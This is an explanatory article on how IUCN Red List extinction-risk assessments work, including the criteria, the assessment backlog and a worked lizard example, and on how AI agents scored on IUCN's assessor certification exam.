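# AI agents on the IUCN Red List assessor exam, and what they could do in extinction risk assessment

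## How a species gets onto the Red List, and why assessments fall behind

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) runs the Red List of Threatened Species, a global list that sorts species by their risk of extinction. In November 2026, Weisz, Dales and colleagues reported in *Evaluating AI agents on the IUCN Red List assessor exam* that AI agents can pass the exam IUCN uses to certify assessors, who work out where on the list a species belongs. The best model answered 96% of the 101 questions correctly on average, against a pass mark of 75%, and an open-weight model running on a single desktop computer also passed.

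A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. This training enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can open a file, search it, run a calculation and look at the result before answering. To use most of the strongest models, people send their text to a data centre and get a reply. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the "weights", anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

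People are interested in such help because IUCN has far too few assessors for the number of species it has to assess, and many of its published assessments are getting old.

### What the list records

IUCN began listing species by extinction risk in the early 1960s, in volumes called Red Data Books. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) describes how the present system replaced them. In the 1980s the Species Survival Commission, IUCN's network of volunteer experts, wanted a more objective and consistent way to assign species to categories. In 1987 it asked the zoologist Georgina Mace to lead the work. IUCN adopted the new numerical system in 1994 and revised it in 2000, partly because of worries about how it handled commercially fished species. The categories and criteria have stayed the same since 2001, but the guidelines for applying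 them have gone through 16 updates.

Seven of the categories form a scale, which runs in order through Least Concern, Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered, Extinct in the Wild and Extinct. Only species in the middle three count as "threatened". Extinct in the Wild is for species that survive only in captivity, in cultivation or in populations well outside their natural range. To choose among the threatened categories, an assessor compares estimates of a species' numbers, decline and range with five sets of numerical rules, called criteria A to E.

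A species can move to a lower or a higher risk category. In the update of 3 December 2026, IUCN moved the sei whale from Endangered to Vulnerable (Hooray News, *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status*, 2026). IUCN projects about 45,000 mature animals today, up from about 15,000 in the mid-1970s, but the population is still 50 to 70 percent below its 1956 level. The Arabian oryx, which hunters had wiped out in the wild by the 1970s, went from Vulnerable to Near Threatened. The Sulawesi babirusa, an Indonesian wild pig, rose two risk categories, from Vulnerable to Critically Endangered, as African swine fever spread among the country's wild pigs.

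Two further labels are not part of the scale. Data Deficient means that someone has assessed the species but found too little information to place it, so it could be safe or nearly extinct. In 2021, 14% of assessed species had this label, according to *Bridging the research-implementation gap in IUCN Red List assessments* (Cazalis, di Marco and colleagues, 2022), which adds that these species can miss out on conservation effort they need. Not Evaluated means that nobody has assessed the species for the list, which is true of most described species. The list leaves out hybrids, domesticated forms and micro-organisms, according to *IUCN Red List*, a page from Greece's environment agency, NECCA.

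The categories are used well outside biology. Governments use them to propose changes to the lists under CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, and to decide which species to protect at home. The Red List Index, which IUCN derives from changes in category, helps the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity track progress towards its targets. Akçakaya and colleagues add that companies use the data to check how their operations affect wildlife, and that large donors such as the Global Environment Facility use the data to decide where to give money. A category that is fifteen years out of date can therefore affect many decisions, probably without anyone noticing its age.

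### From raw data to publication

An assessment is the documented case for placing a species in a category, including its evidence, map and criteria. IUCN set out the procedure in its *Rules of Procedure for IUCN Red List Assessments 2017–2020* (2016), and an annex to those rules (2016) describes each step. IUCN's terms of reference for 2021–2025 (2022) keep the central requirements on review and reassessment.

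Red List Authorities handle most of the work. Each is a group of experts responsible for a set of species, and each has a coordinator. The Cat Specialist Group covers the cat family, for example, and BirdLife International covers all birds. Assessments also come from large projects run by IUCN and its partners, such as the Global Mammal Assessment. Others come from outsiders, including university teams and national red-listing programmes. All assessments go to the Red List Unit, the IUCN staff who check and publish them.

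The first job is to collect evidence. A coordinator or project team lists the species to cover and checks the list against the Species Information Service (SIS), the IUCN database that holds every published assessment, in case names or species boundaries have changed. Contributors, IUCN's term for people who supply data, then send in what they have, such as journal articles, unpublished surveys, databases or satellite images. The evidence has to cover the species' entire global range, so one expert's knowledge of one country is rarely enough. For the oryx, the Environment Agency – Abu Dhabi led a regional review that brought together the countries where wild herds live. A big project needs a fair amount of administration before any of this starts. IUCN's *The GAA A Guide to Assessing Amphibians* (2024) tells organisers to write a work plan with deadlines and each person's role at each stage.

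Someone also has to draw a range map that meets IUCN's mapping standards. According to *IUCN Red List Assessment Resources*, eligible Red List Authorities can get free licences for mapping software, along with scripts for it, but the Red List Unit can't train people to use them.

The assessor then turns the evidence into estimates, compares those with the criteria, and writes up the case. One person can do this alone, or a group can do it by email or at a workshop, where experts correct the data and maps and agree on a category, often with a facilitator. The annex allows for workshops in IUCN's own projects only "if sufficient funds are in place". Otherwise, staff or species experts write the drafts and ask others for comments.

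IUCN will not publish an assessment that lacks the required supporting information. It also recommends a longer set of fields, and a third set is optional. Assessors have many documents to consult. The *GTA Reassessment Guidelines* (2026), which Botanic Gardens Conservation International (BGCI) wrote for people who reassess trees, refers them to the categories and criteria, the guidelines, the mapping standards, the supporting-information guidelines, the classification schemes and the rules of procedure.

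One part of the job has been open to automation for at least a decade. SIS includes a "criteria calculator", which takes the assessor's estimates and works out which criteria the species meets. The calculator can't do the harder work of judging whether a population estimate is any good, or whether a decline in one valley is evidence about the species as a whole.

Every assessment needs at least one named reviewer who took no part in it as an assessor or contributor. The reviewer must agree that the assessor has read the data correctly and handled uncertainty sensibly. If the assessor did not use the calculator, the reviewer also checks that the category follows from the numbers. Red List Authorities have three months by default to complete the review. Some groups use more than one reviewer. According to IUCN Marine Biodiversity Unit's *MBU Red List Workshops*, each marine assessment gets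 two independent reviewers, one who knows the species and one who knows the criteria.

The Red List Unit checks assessments last, and how closely it checks them depends on where they came from. For those from a Red List Authority, staff make random checks on the criteria and supporting information, proofread the text and go back to the coordinator with any problems. They check project assessments more lightly, because project staff should already have gone through every one. Assessments from outsiders may arrive without any review, so the unit returns the poor ones with reasons and finds reviewers for the rest. Random checks catch only some errors, so for many species the independent reviewer is the last person to examine the reasoning closely. The quality of review therefore matters to any plan for producing drafts faster.

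Accepted assessments are then held for one of the periodic updates of the Red List website. The Marine Biodiversity Unit tells workshop participants to expect at least a year, on average, between the workshop and publication.

IUCN wants every published species reassessed, "resources permitting," at least once every ten years and preferably every five. A reassessment takes less work than a first assessment. The assessor first checks that the name still refers to the same species, because taxonomists often split and merge species. If it does, the assessor starts from a copy of the old assessment, looks for new information, edits the text and data fields, changes the category if the new estimates require it, and sends the draft to review.

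Much of reassessment is correcting earlier entries. Shanahan (2026), in *Nature Beat #131*, reports that BirdLife International assessed 410 bird species for the December 2026 update and changed the status of 79. Only 15 of those changes reflected a real improvement or decline in the species' condition, and most of the others were corrections. Birds are among the best-studied animals, so older entries for beetles or orchids probably need at least as much correction. Changes in the guidelines can also make an entry out of date even when the species' condition has barely changed. Since 2022, for instance, dependence on conservation work has no longer qualified a species for Near Threatened.

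### Who does the work, and what the certificate is for

Cazalis and colleagues define an assessor as an appointed expert, "often a volunteer". The paid workers are mainly the staff of the Red List Unit, the staff of IUCN and partner projects, and consultants whom some projects hire to compile data. People fit much of the remaining work around other jobs. Discover Wildlife's *The IUCN Red List* quotes an estimate of about 25,000 experts across zoos, botanical gardens, universities and charities, but says an exact figure is hard to give. The estimate includes people who only supply data, and it doesn't measure how many hours any of them can spare.

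A reviewer can't have contributed data to the assessment or helped to write it. This is not much of an obstacle for a well-known mammal, but the people who know enough to review a draft on an obscure group of plants may be the ones who supplied its data.

Anyone can train as an assessor through the free online course on IUCN's Red List assessor training page. The course has six modules for people who want to assess species globally. IUCN estimates that they take about nine hours in total, including six hours on the categories and criteria. A final exam follows, and a score of 75% earns a Certificate of Achievement. IUCN wants a higher score from some people, including its trainers, Red List Unit staff and managers of assessment projects.

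IUCN describes the certificate only as proof that the holder has passed the course. The holder's drafts still need an independent reviewer and go through the Red List Unit. The certificate doesn't come with access to the database. NECCA's *Assessment process* explains that assessors who have no SIS account and don't belong to the Species Survival Commission's network must contact the Red List Unit to agree on how to submit their work. Passing the course also doesn't make anyone an expert on bats or mosses, yet GBIF's *Red List assessment process*, from the organisation that runs the largest open database of species records, describes assessors as experts who know a group of species well enough to apply the criteria "in an informed way".

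Trainers also differ in how much weight they put on the exam. Herbier de Guinée's *Report on IUCN Red List training* covers the first course that a qualified trainer taught in Guinea. The organisers recorded the participants' exam scores but chose not to use them as a benchmark, partly because some of the materials did not exist in French. They still concluded that people could start compiling assessments, with help from someone who had access to SIS.

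### The size of the backlog

The December 2026 update brought the list to 180,090 assessed species, of which 50,633 are threatened, according to Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026). Fourteen months earlier, the totals were 172,620 and 48,646, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025). The list grew by 7,470 species in that time. To reach IUCN's target of 260,000 species by 2030, assessors would have to add almost 80,000 in about four years, roughly three times the recent pace.

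Coverage is uneven across groups. Plants are the largest group on the list. Akçakaya and colleagues count 76,864 plant species, about 45% of the total, against 38% for vertebrates and 17% for invertebrates. Yet Weisz and colleagues put the share of plant species assessed at under 20%, because there are so many plants. The share is far smaller for insects and fungi. When experts do assess a neglected group, they can find that many of its species are threatened. The first comprehensive global assessment of freshwater molluscs, also part of the December update, covered 5,586 species and found 44% of them threatened. The figure for the whole list is about 28%, but the list isn't a representative sample of nature because it depends on which groups experts have assessed.

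Older assessments are going out of date faster than assessors can renew them. Cazalis and colleagues found that 18% of assessments were past the ten-year limit in 2021. Weisz and colleagues now put the share that are at least ten years old at over 30%, or more than 50,000 species. The list's growth is part of the reason, because each new species will need to be reassessed within a decade. Reassessing all 180,090 listed species every ten years would take about 18,000 reassessments a year, and the five-year cycle that IUCN would prefer would take about 36,000, in addition to the work of assessing new species.

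Weisz and colleagues blame limited funding and too few assessors for the delays. Four years earlier, Cazalis and colleagues had described the list's budget and staff as largely insufficient. They also found that assessors applied the criteria inconsistently, both between and within groups of species, and that detailed guidelines had reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Producing more drafts would not fix this inconsistency, and could make it worse if reviews became hastier.

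The delay also affects threatened species. Cazalis and colleagues found about 2,100 species that had gone some 25 years without a new assessment, and more than half of them were listed as threatened.

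## What the exam asks: applying the criteria to a species

IUCN's online course for assessors ends with an exam, which in late 2025 had 25 questions and lasted three hours. The pass mark is 75%, which means 19 correct answers if every question counts equally. Candidates may consult the rules and guidelines during the exam, and in late 2025 they could also use any online tool, including AI. Anyone who failed could retake it as often as they liked. IUCN offers one version for global assessors and another for regional assessors, who work on national or regional lists. Each course module also has short tests, with a pass mark of 70%.

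People who need a higher score take a separate exam. According to IUCN, they must ask the Red List Unit for an enrolment key to open it. The pass mark is 90%, though partner institutions can decide whether their own staff must meet it. In-person workshops use a shorter test. IUCN's template agenda for them includes an open-book test of 20 multiple-choice questions on the third day.

Candidates can consult the rules during the exam, so they have little to memorize, but they must find the rule that fits each case and apply it correctly. That is harder than it sounds, because the guidelines run to well over 100 pages, about 40 of which define terms.

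### The five criteria

*IUCN Red List Categories and Criteria* (IUCN, 2012), a booklet of about 30 pages, contains the rules. *Guidelines for Using the IUCN Red List Categories and Criteria* (IUCN, 2024) explains how to apply them.

Each criterion covers a different sign of extinction risk. Criterion A covers steep declines, and B covers small ranges. C is for populations that are small and shrinking, while D is for those so small or confined that they are at risk even without a decline. E uses a calculated probability of extinction, usually from a computer model of the population.

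A species has to meet only one criterion to count as threatened. The assessor tests it against as many as the data allow, and the most serious result decides the category. Akçakaya and colleagues compare this to the way emergency doctors act on a patient's worst symptom instead of averaging all the symptoms. Having several criteria also helps when data are missing. Nobody has counted the populations of most fishes, invertebrates or plants, but an assessor can often apply criterion B, the most widely used of the five, because it needs only a map and some evidence about habitat.

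| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1.** Past reduction in population; causes reversible, understood and ended | at least 50% | at least 70% | at least 90% |
| **A2, A3, A4.** Other reductions: past (A2), future (A3), or a period spanning both (A4) | at least 30% | at least 50% | at least 80% |
| **B1.** Extent of occurrence | under 20,000 km² | under 5,000 km² | under 100 km² |
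| **B2.** Area of occupancy | under 2,000 km² | under 500 km² | under 10 km² |
| B1 and B2 also need two of: (a) severe fragmentation or few locations; (b) continuing decline; (c) extreme fluctuations | for (a), at most 10 locations | for (a), at most 5 locations | for (a), 1 location |
| **C.** Mature individuals, plus either C1 or C2 | under 10,000 | under 2,500 | under 250 |
| **C1.** Continuing decline of a set size | at least 10% in 10 years or 3 generations | at least 20% in 5 years or 2 generations | at least 25% in 3 years or 1 generation |
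| **C2.** Continuing decline at any rate, plus (a)(i) only small subpopulations, (a)(ii) nearly all individuals in one subpopulation, or (b) extreme fluctuations | (i) none above 1,000; (ii) 100% in one | (i) none above 250; (ii) at least 95% in one | (i) none above 50; (ii) at least 90% in one |
| **D.** Mature individuals | under 1,000 (D1) | under 250 | under 50 |
| **D2.** Very restricted range, with a threat that could quickly make the species Critically Endangered or Extinct | typically under 20 km² occupied, or at most 5 locations | not used | not used |
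| **E.** Probability of extinction in the wild | at least 10% in 100 years | at least 20% in 20 years or 5 generations | at least 50% in 10 years or 3 generations |

Criterion A measures population reduction over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. The longer period also applies wherever else the table gives both years and generations. Periods that run into the future can extend at most 100 years ahead, even for very long-lived species.

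IUCN chose the exact thresholds partly for convenience. It admits that it has no formal justification for them and relied on wide consultation, but some have practical reasons. IUCN set the highest threshold in criterion A at 90% because a species that had to decline further might die out before anyone could list it as Critically Endangered. The lowest was 20% in the 1994 rules, and IUCN later raised it to 30% so that assessors would be less likely to mistake ordinary fluctuations for a real decline.

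### What the terms mean

The same thresholds apply to whales, mosses and beetles. IUCN accounts for the differences between them in its definitions of what assessors measure, and several of these definitions are narrower than everyday usage.

A mature individual is one known or inferred to be able to reproduce. Juveniles and animals past breeding age don't count. An uneven sex ratio can also reduce the number. In IUCN's example, a population with 100 males and 500 females able to breed may contain as few as 200 mature individuals if the species is strictly monogamous. Assessors need a rule of thumb for some organisms, such as soil fungi, which are mostly out of sight. They may count each visible fruiting body as ten mature individuals if the fruiting bodies are at least 10 metres apart.

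Generation length is the average age of the parents of the current newborns. It falls between the age at first breeding and the age of the oldest breeders. Criterion A measures the period of decline in generations because long-lived species recover slowly, although hunting or habitat loss can reduce them just as fast as short-lived ones. If adults die at a steady rate, an assessor can estimate generation length by dividing 1 by the yearly death rate and adding the age at first breeding. For a species that people hunt or fish heavily, the assessor has to use the generation length from before the exploitation began. Killing the older animals shortens the generations, so using the current length would shorten the period over which the decline is measured. The species could then be placed in a lower category, which might encourage still more hunting.

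The extent of occurrence measures how widely a species is spread. The assessor normally draws the smallest polygon without inward corners that encloses every site where the species now lives, and takes the whole area inside. This includes any unsuitable land between the sites, because the measure is meant to show how far the risk is spread. A fire or disease outbreak is less likely to reach all the sites if they are far apart.

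The area of occupancy is the part of that polygon where the species actually lives. The assessor lays a grid of 2 km by 2 km squares over the map, counts the squares that contain the species, and multiplies by 4 km². The result depends heavily on the size of the squares. In an IUCN example, the same records cover 10 km² on a 1 km grid, 24 km² on a 2 km grid and 48 km² on a 4 km grid. The thresholds in criterion B assume the 2 km grid. With squares of 3.2 km or more, a single occupied square would exceed the 10 km² limit for Critically Endangered, so no species could meet it.

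In Red List assessments, a location is an area in which one threatening event could rapidly affect every individual of the species present. Its size therefore depends on the threat. If the worst plausible threat is a volcano, all the sites within reach of one eruption are a single location, even if they are many kilometres apart. If there is no plausible threat, an assessor can't count locations.

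A continuing decline is one that is likely to carry on unless somebody acts. It may already be under way, or an assessor may predict it with high certainty. Under criteria B and C2 it can be of any size, and under B it can be a decline in habitat instead of in the number of animals. A reduction under criterion A, by contrast, has to reach a set percentage but may already have ended.

The table also uses three less common terms. Subpopulations are groups that exchange very few breeding individuals, typically one a year or less. A species is severely fragmented if more than half of its individuals or occupied habitat is in patches that are both isolated and too small to support a lasting population. Extreme fluctuations are rapid and frequent swings in numbers or range, typically tenfold or more.

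### Working through an invented species

Suppose an assessor in 2026 is assessing an invented lizard that lives only in seven separate blocks of old forest. The lizards first breed at age three, and about 20% of the adults die each year. The generation length is therefore 3 + 1/0.20 = 8 years. Three generations are 24 years, so criterion A covers 2002 to 2026.

Survey teams walked the same routes through all seven blocks in 2002 and 2014. From their sightings, they estimated 40,000 adult lizards the first time and 29,200 the second, a fall of 27% in 12 years. Nobody has surveyed the lizards since. Companies are clearing the forest for plantations, and satellite images show new clearings every year up to 2025, but clouds hide too much of the forest for anyone to measure how much is lost each year.

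The assessor can't compare the 27% directly with the thresholds, because it covers only half of the 24 years. For the other half, the assessor has to assume how the decline continued after 2014.

One possibility is a constant rate of decline, in which the population loses the same percentage every year. This would make sense if the companies cleared a fixed share of the remaining forest each year, for instance because they took the most accessible land first. The population would then fall by another 27% between 2014 and 2026:

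Reduction = 1 − (29,200 ÷ 40,000)^(24 ÷ 12) = 1 − 0.73² = 47%

This is above the 30% threshold for Vulnerable but below the 50% threshold for Endangered.

The other possibility is a constant yearly loss, in which the same number of lizards disappears every year. IUCN recommends this pattern when a threat destroys a similar area of habitat each year. The population fell by 10,800 in the first 12 years, or 900 a year. Another 12 years at that pace would leave 18,400:

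Reduction = (40,000 − 18,400) ÷ 40,000 = 54%

The lizard would now be Endangered. Both calculations are correct and both use the same two surveys.

The choice of pattern doesn't always change the category. In one IUCN example, a species with a generation length of 20 years declined by 30% over one generation. Assuming a constant rate of decline gives a reduction of 66% over three generations, and assuming a constant yearly loss gives 69%, so the species is Endangered either way. The lizard's category depends on the pattern because its two results fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

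The assessor also has to consider whether the decline might have sped up or stopped. If the loss in the second 12 years was twice as steep, at 54%, the total reduction would be 66%, which is still Endangered. If clearing had stopped in 2014 and the lizard population had stayed stable, the reduction would be only 27%. The satellite images make that very unlikely. They also show that the cause of the decline hasn't ended, so the assessor uses A2, which has lower thresholds, instead of A1.

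A3 and A4 would require a forecast. A constant loss of 900 lizards a year would wipe out the species in about 20 years, making it Critically Endangered under A3. But if about 40% of the remaining forest stands on slopes too steep for plantations, the constant loss can't continue until no lizards are left, and under either pattern of decline, no 24-year period reaches the 80% needed for Critically Endangered. The assessor has no permits or plans to show how fast future clearing will be, so it is reasonable to rely on A2 and explain why in the text.

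The assessor next applies criterion B. The extent of occurrence is 24,000 km², too large for B1. The lizard occupies 75 squares of the grid, which gives an area of occupancy of 300 km². That is within the 500 km² limit for Endangered under B2, but the species must also meet two of three further conditions. The forest is still shrinking, so the lizard meets the condition on continuing decline. There is no sign of extreme fluctuations.

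This leaves fragmentation and the number of locations. A block of forest with more than 2,000 adults is easily large enough to sustain a population, so the species isn't severely fragmented. A single plantation project could clear most of one block but wouldn't reach the next, so each block is one location. Seven locations are too many for Endangered, which allows at most five, but within the limit of ten for Vulnerable. The species is therefore Vulnerable under criterion B, even though its area is small enough for Endangered.

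The remaining criteria don't change the result. The species still has roughly 18,000 to 21,000 adults, too many for C or D1, and its range is too large for D2. Nobody has built the population model that E would need.

The assessor now has a result between Vulnerable and Endangered from criterion A, and Vulnerable from criterion B. When the plausible values cover two threatened categories, IUCN recommends the higher one as a precaution. The published listing would be:

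**EN A2bc**

"EN" stands for Endangered and "A2" for a past reduction whose causes may not have ended. The lowercase letters give the type of evidence: "b" is an index of abundance, here the repeated surveys, and "c" is a decline in range or habitat. Only the criteria for the highest category go into the code. The assessor records the other result, VU B2ab(iii,v), in the written rationale. In that code, "a" refers to the number of locations and "b" to continuing decline in habitat ("iii") and mature individuals ("v").

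If the assessor could have shown that the rate of decline was constant, the species would have qualified as Vulnerable under both criteria, and the listing would have been VU A2bc; B2ab(iii,v). Semicolons separate criteria, and a plus sign joins numbered parts of the same criterion, as in A2c+3c.

### Looking up, calculating and judging

Some of this work is finding the right rules, which are spread across the documents. The assessor has to know that the period is three generations, that Endangered allows no more than five locations, and that a result spanning two categories goes to the higher one.

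Other steps are arithmetic. Once an assessor has chosen a pattern of decline, they can calculate the population reduction from the two surveys. They can calculate the area from the number of occupied squares. IUCN provides spreadsheets for generation length and population reduction, and the criteria calculator in its database can work out the category.

The hardest steps require the assessor to decide what weak evidence supports. The assessor must judge whether the survey routes represented the whole forest, whether clearing has taken a steady share of the forest or a steady area, and whether one project could clear more than one block. No formula can settle these questions, and two competent assessors might answer them differently. The answers can easily change the category. If one project could clear three neighbouring blocks, they would count as one location and the total would drop from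 seven to five. The lizard would then be Endangered under criterion B as well, whatever the pattern of decline. If new images showed that clearing had stopped in 2014, and the population had stayed level since, the reduction would be 27% and there would be no continuing decline. The lizard would no longer be threatened under A or B, and would probably be Near Threatened.

### How IUCN deals with uncertainty

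Good data across a species' whole range are very rare, so IUCN encourages assessors to use weaker evidence as long as they say what kind it is. IUCN distinguishes five kinds. Observed figures come directly from well-documented observations, such as a count of every known adult. Estimated figures come from samples and calculations, and projected figures extend an estimate into the future or to places that nobody has surveyed. Inferred figures come from indirect evidence of the same general type as the figure, such as using fishing catches to work out a change in the number of fish. Suspected figures come from evidence of a different type, such as using the spread of a disease to judge how far a population has fallen.

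Each criterion has a minimum standard of evidence, and a species whose numbers meet the threshold still fails the criterion if the evidence isn't good enough. A suspected reduction is enough for criterion A, so forest loss could have supported a listing for the lizard even without surveys. Criterion C1 is stricter and requires at least an estimated decline.

For an uncertain number, the assessor gives a best estimate and a range of plausible values. The range can come from expert opinion or from statistics, for which IUCN suggests a 90% confidence interval. When several patterns of decline are plausible and there is no reason to prefer one, the range covers the results from all of them. For the lizard, the range is 47% to 54%. The assessor has to justify leaving the zero-decline case out of it.

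A range can produce more than one category, but the Red List publishes only one. The choice depends partly on how cautious the assessor is. Someone who demands strong evidence before calling a species threatened would list the lizard as Vulnerable. IUCN tells assessors to avoid that attitude and be "precautionary but realistic". Its database has a setting for this, where lower values mean more caution. IUCN suggests a value between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly more cautious than the midpoint. It also warns against reasoning from the worst case, which can put species in unrealistically high categories.

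This policy seems sensible for a list meant to warn people in time, but it means poor data can put a species in a higher category than good data would. A new survey that found about 21,000 lizards would support the constant rate, and therefore a listing of Vulnerable. The assessor could then correct the category at once and give new information as the reason. By contrast, a species whose condition has really improved can move down only after five years of not meeting the higher category's criteria.

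The code doesn't show how firm a listing is. "EN A2bc" can come from two surveys and some cloudy satellite images or from a careful count every year. The assessor is supposed to record the range of possible categories in the documentation, so readers have to check there to judge how firm the listing is.

IUCN reserves the Data Deficient category for species whose data are so uncertain that any category is plausible, and discourages assessors from using it freely. Clear damage to a species' only known habitat may justify a threatened category even if there is little direct information about the species itself. Akçakaya and colleagues report that the share of assessed species listed as Data Deficient has been falling for a decade, and think the likely reasons are better guidance and more available data.

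### Common mistakes

Most mistakes with the criteria come from getting the definitions wrong, according to IUCN. A typical mistake is measuring a decline over the wrong period. The lizard's 27% decline covers only 12 of the 24 years, so someone who compared it with the 30% threshold would wrongly conclude that the species didn't meet criterion A. Underestimating generation length can cause the same error. If the assessor had put it at four years instead of eight, the period would have been 12 years, and at a constant rate the reduction would again have been 27%.

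Assessors also make many mistakes with maps. They sometimes measure the area of occupancy on very detailed maps, which makes it too small, or on coarse ones, which makes it too large. If the lizard's 75 squares fell within 25 squares of a 10 km grid, its area of occupancy would appear to be 2,500 km², and the lizard would not meet criterion B2. Some assessors add up the patches of suitable habitat and compare the total with the thresholds for extent of occurrence. This can make a widespread species look threatened, because those thresholds apply to the whole polygon, including the gaps.

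People also confuse locations with subpopulations or with places on a map. A hundred isolated ponds may be one location if a single event could poison them all, while one large subpopulation may cover several locations if no single event could reach all of it. Severe fragmentation is a separate concept. It requires more than half of the individuals, or of the occupied habitat, to be in small, isolated patches, so having many such patches isn't enough.

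An assessor may estimate population size by multiplying the density of animals by the area they live in and by the proportion that are adults. IUCN warns that this often gives far too high a number. Surveyors tend to work where a species is common, so applying the density from those places to the entire extent of occurrence counts animals on unsuitable land where none live. Assuming that half of the animals are adults is also a mistake, because the proportion differs so much between species.

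The way reductions are averaged can also change the category. In one of IUCN's examples, a marine species has three subpopulations. Over three generations, the Pacific one fell by 37%, the Atlantic one stayed level and the Indian Ocean one fell by 94%. A simple average gives a reduction of 44%, which would make the species Vulnerable. But the Indian Ocean had 25,000 of the original 43,000 individuals, so its decline should count for more. Weighting each subpopulation's reduction by its original size gives 63%, which makes the species Endangered.

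## How the agents were tested and what they scored

A PhD student in computer science ran the first trials in late 2025, soon after arriving at Cambridge. The student hoped to improve LIFE and STAR, two measures of how human activity affects species' extinction risk. *A North Star for my PhD* (2025) lists more accurate and up-to-date Red List data as one way to do so. An earlier note, *Hello World* (2025), mentions a planned meeting with Michael Dales, who later co-wrote the preprint on the exam.

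*Research Idea IUCN Red List AI to Accelerate Red List Assessments* reports that the student took IUCN's assessor course to see what the work involved. The student scored 80% on the final exam and found the questions hard even with ChatGPT's help. The next step was to give the exam to Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that programmers mainly use to write software.

### Turning the exam into a test for an agent

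IUCN's exam is a web page, so the student first had to turn it into files. Claude Code wrote three scripts for the test. The first extracted the 25 questions from the page's code and saved them as text. The second took the accepted answers from the page of a submitted attempt. The third compared the agent's answers with the accepted ones. It checked only the final answers, so the agent got the point for a right answer even if its reasoning was faulty.

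The agent also needed the rules, which IUCN publishes as PDFs. The student used another script to convert them into text files and save the images and diagrams alongside. An instruction file listed the official documents the agent should consult.

The student started each exam with a single command. Claude Code then created 25 separate tasks, one per question, and ran them at the same time. Each task followed the instruction file, looked up the rules and returned an answer with a short explanation. Because the tasks were separate, a mistake on one question couldn't affect the others, and the searches for all 25 questions didn't have to fit in the model's limited working memory at once. A human candidate works through the questions in one sitting, with about seven minutes for each.

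Suppose a question gave the invented lizard's two survey totals, age at first breeding and adult death rate, and asked for its category under criterion A, assuming a constant rate of decline. An agent could search the guidelines for "generation length", find the formula and work out that the period is 24 years. It could then calculate the 47% reduction, compare it with the thresholds and answer "Vulnerable". It could make a mistake at any of these steps, and the marking script would show only that the final answer was wrong.

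### The results from 2025

In November 2025, Claude Code took five exams of 25 questions each. It passed four and averaged 80%, with a best score of 88%. Its average matched the student's own score, but the student was one computer scientist who had help from ChatGPT, so the match doesn't show how the agent compares with a typical candidate or an experienced assessor.

The student made small changes to the instructions, thinking that better ones would fix the wrong answers. By early December, Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet model, had passed all eight exams with an average of 86%. The changes may have helped, but there were too few questions to be sure. The averages correspond to about 100 correct answers out of 125 in the first trial and 172 out of 200 in the second. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six if the agent's accuracy had not really changed.

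The exams may also have shared questions, since the eight exams had 200 questions between them and the benchmark that followed a year later had only 101. If the student changed the instructions after seeing which questions the agent missed, and some of those questions came up again, the 86% would be slightly too high.

People who saw a demonstration asked whether the task needed such a large model and how well the model would do from memory, so the student tested both. The average score fell to 61% with Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, and to 59% without the guidelines. Neither drop is likely to be due to luck, even if each figure came from a single exam.

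The larger model had evidently learned a fair amount about the Red List in training, but not enough to pass without the documents. The smaller model failed even with them. An assistant for assessors would therefore need a capable model and access to the current rules.

The trials don't show why the agent still got 14% of the answers wrong. It may have failed to find the right rule, or found it and applied it badly. Researchers used a method in an earlier conservation exam that could help separate the two. According to Imperial College London's *AI Assistants to Transform Conservation*, they gave that exam to ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models answered from memory in a "closed book" version, and in one "open book" version the researchers gave each model the exact passage that contained the answer.

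Claude Code had a harder job than the models in that open-book test because it had to find the passage itself. If someone gave it the right passage for each Red List question, any remaining mistakes would come from applying the rule. That would help anyone building an assistant decide what to improve, since better instructions or a better index might fix failed searches, but an agent that misapplies a rule it has just read probably needs a better model.

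### The benchmark of 101 questions

Weisz and colleagues published their larger test on 3 November 2026. Their benchmark had 101 questions from the official exam. They reported results over five attempts, or 505 answers per model, compared with about 200 in the student's second trial.

Several frontier models (the most capable available) from Anthropic and OpenAI reliably scored above 75%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, with a mean accuracy of 96%. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8 Flash, which the researchers ran on a Mac Studio desktop computer, averaged 81%.

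Mean accuracy is the share of all the answers that were correct:

Mean accuracy = correct answers ÷ (101 questions × 5 attempts)

The researchers also calculated a majority-vote score, for which they marked only the answer that the model gave most often in its five attempts at each question. If a model answers B, B, C, B and A, and B is correct, the question counts as 60% correct in the mean accuracy but fully correct in the majority vote.

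Majority voting raised Claude Opus 5 to 99% and Qwen3.8 Flash to 87%. If each of the 101 questions was marked either right or wrong, these scores mean that Claude Opus 5 missed one question and Qwen3.8 Flash missed 13.

The local model's 81% is close to the 80% that Claude Code averaged in the first trial, in November 2025, using a model in Anthropic's data centres. The local model reached this level within a year, but the comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of questions and possibly different instructions.

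The code for running the test and analysing the results is public. The questions and answer keys are confidential because IUCN still uses the exam to certify assessors. The transcripts, which are full records of what an agent did in each run, are also confidential because they include the questions and accepted answers. Researchers who want to repeat the test can ask the Red List Unit for access, which it grants case by case.

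Weisz and colleagues archived the transcripts on Harbor Hub, and the model names in their tables link to the matching runs, which readers need permission to open. The site belongs to Harbor, an open-source framework developed by Laude Institute for testing AI agents. Quesma's *Migrating CompileBench to Harbor* explains that Harbor tests agents in containers. These are isolated software environments that can start from the same state each time, which makes runs easier to repeat.

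Outsiders can therefore check how the code works, but they need the unit's permission to see which questions a model missed and what it did before answering. The restriction is reasonable for an exam still in use, and it helps keep the questions out of future models' training data. But it makes the errors harder to study. An independent ecologist would need permission to find out, for instance, whether the local model tends to confuse locations with subpopulations or makes mistakes with generation length.

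### How precise the scores are

IUCN could have asked many other questions about the same rules, and a model's score would have been somewhat different on those. The usual way to estimate the difference is a 95% margin of error:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. For Qwen3.8 Flash, p is 0.81 and n is 101, so the margin is 7.7 percentage points. Its accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be from 73% to 89%, and the bottom of that range is below the pass mark.

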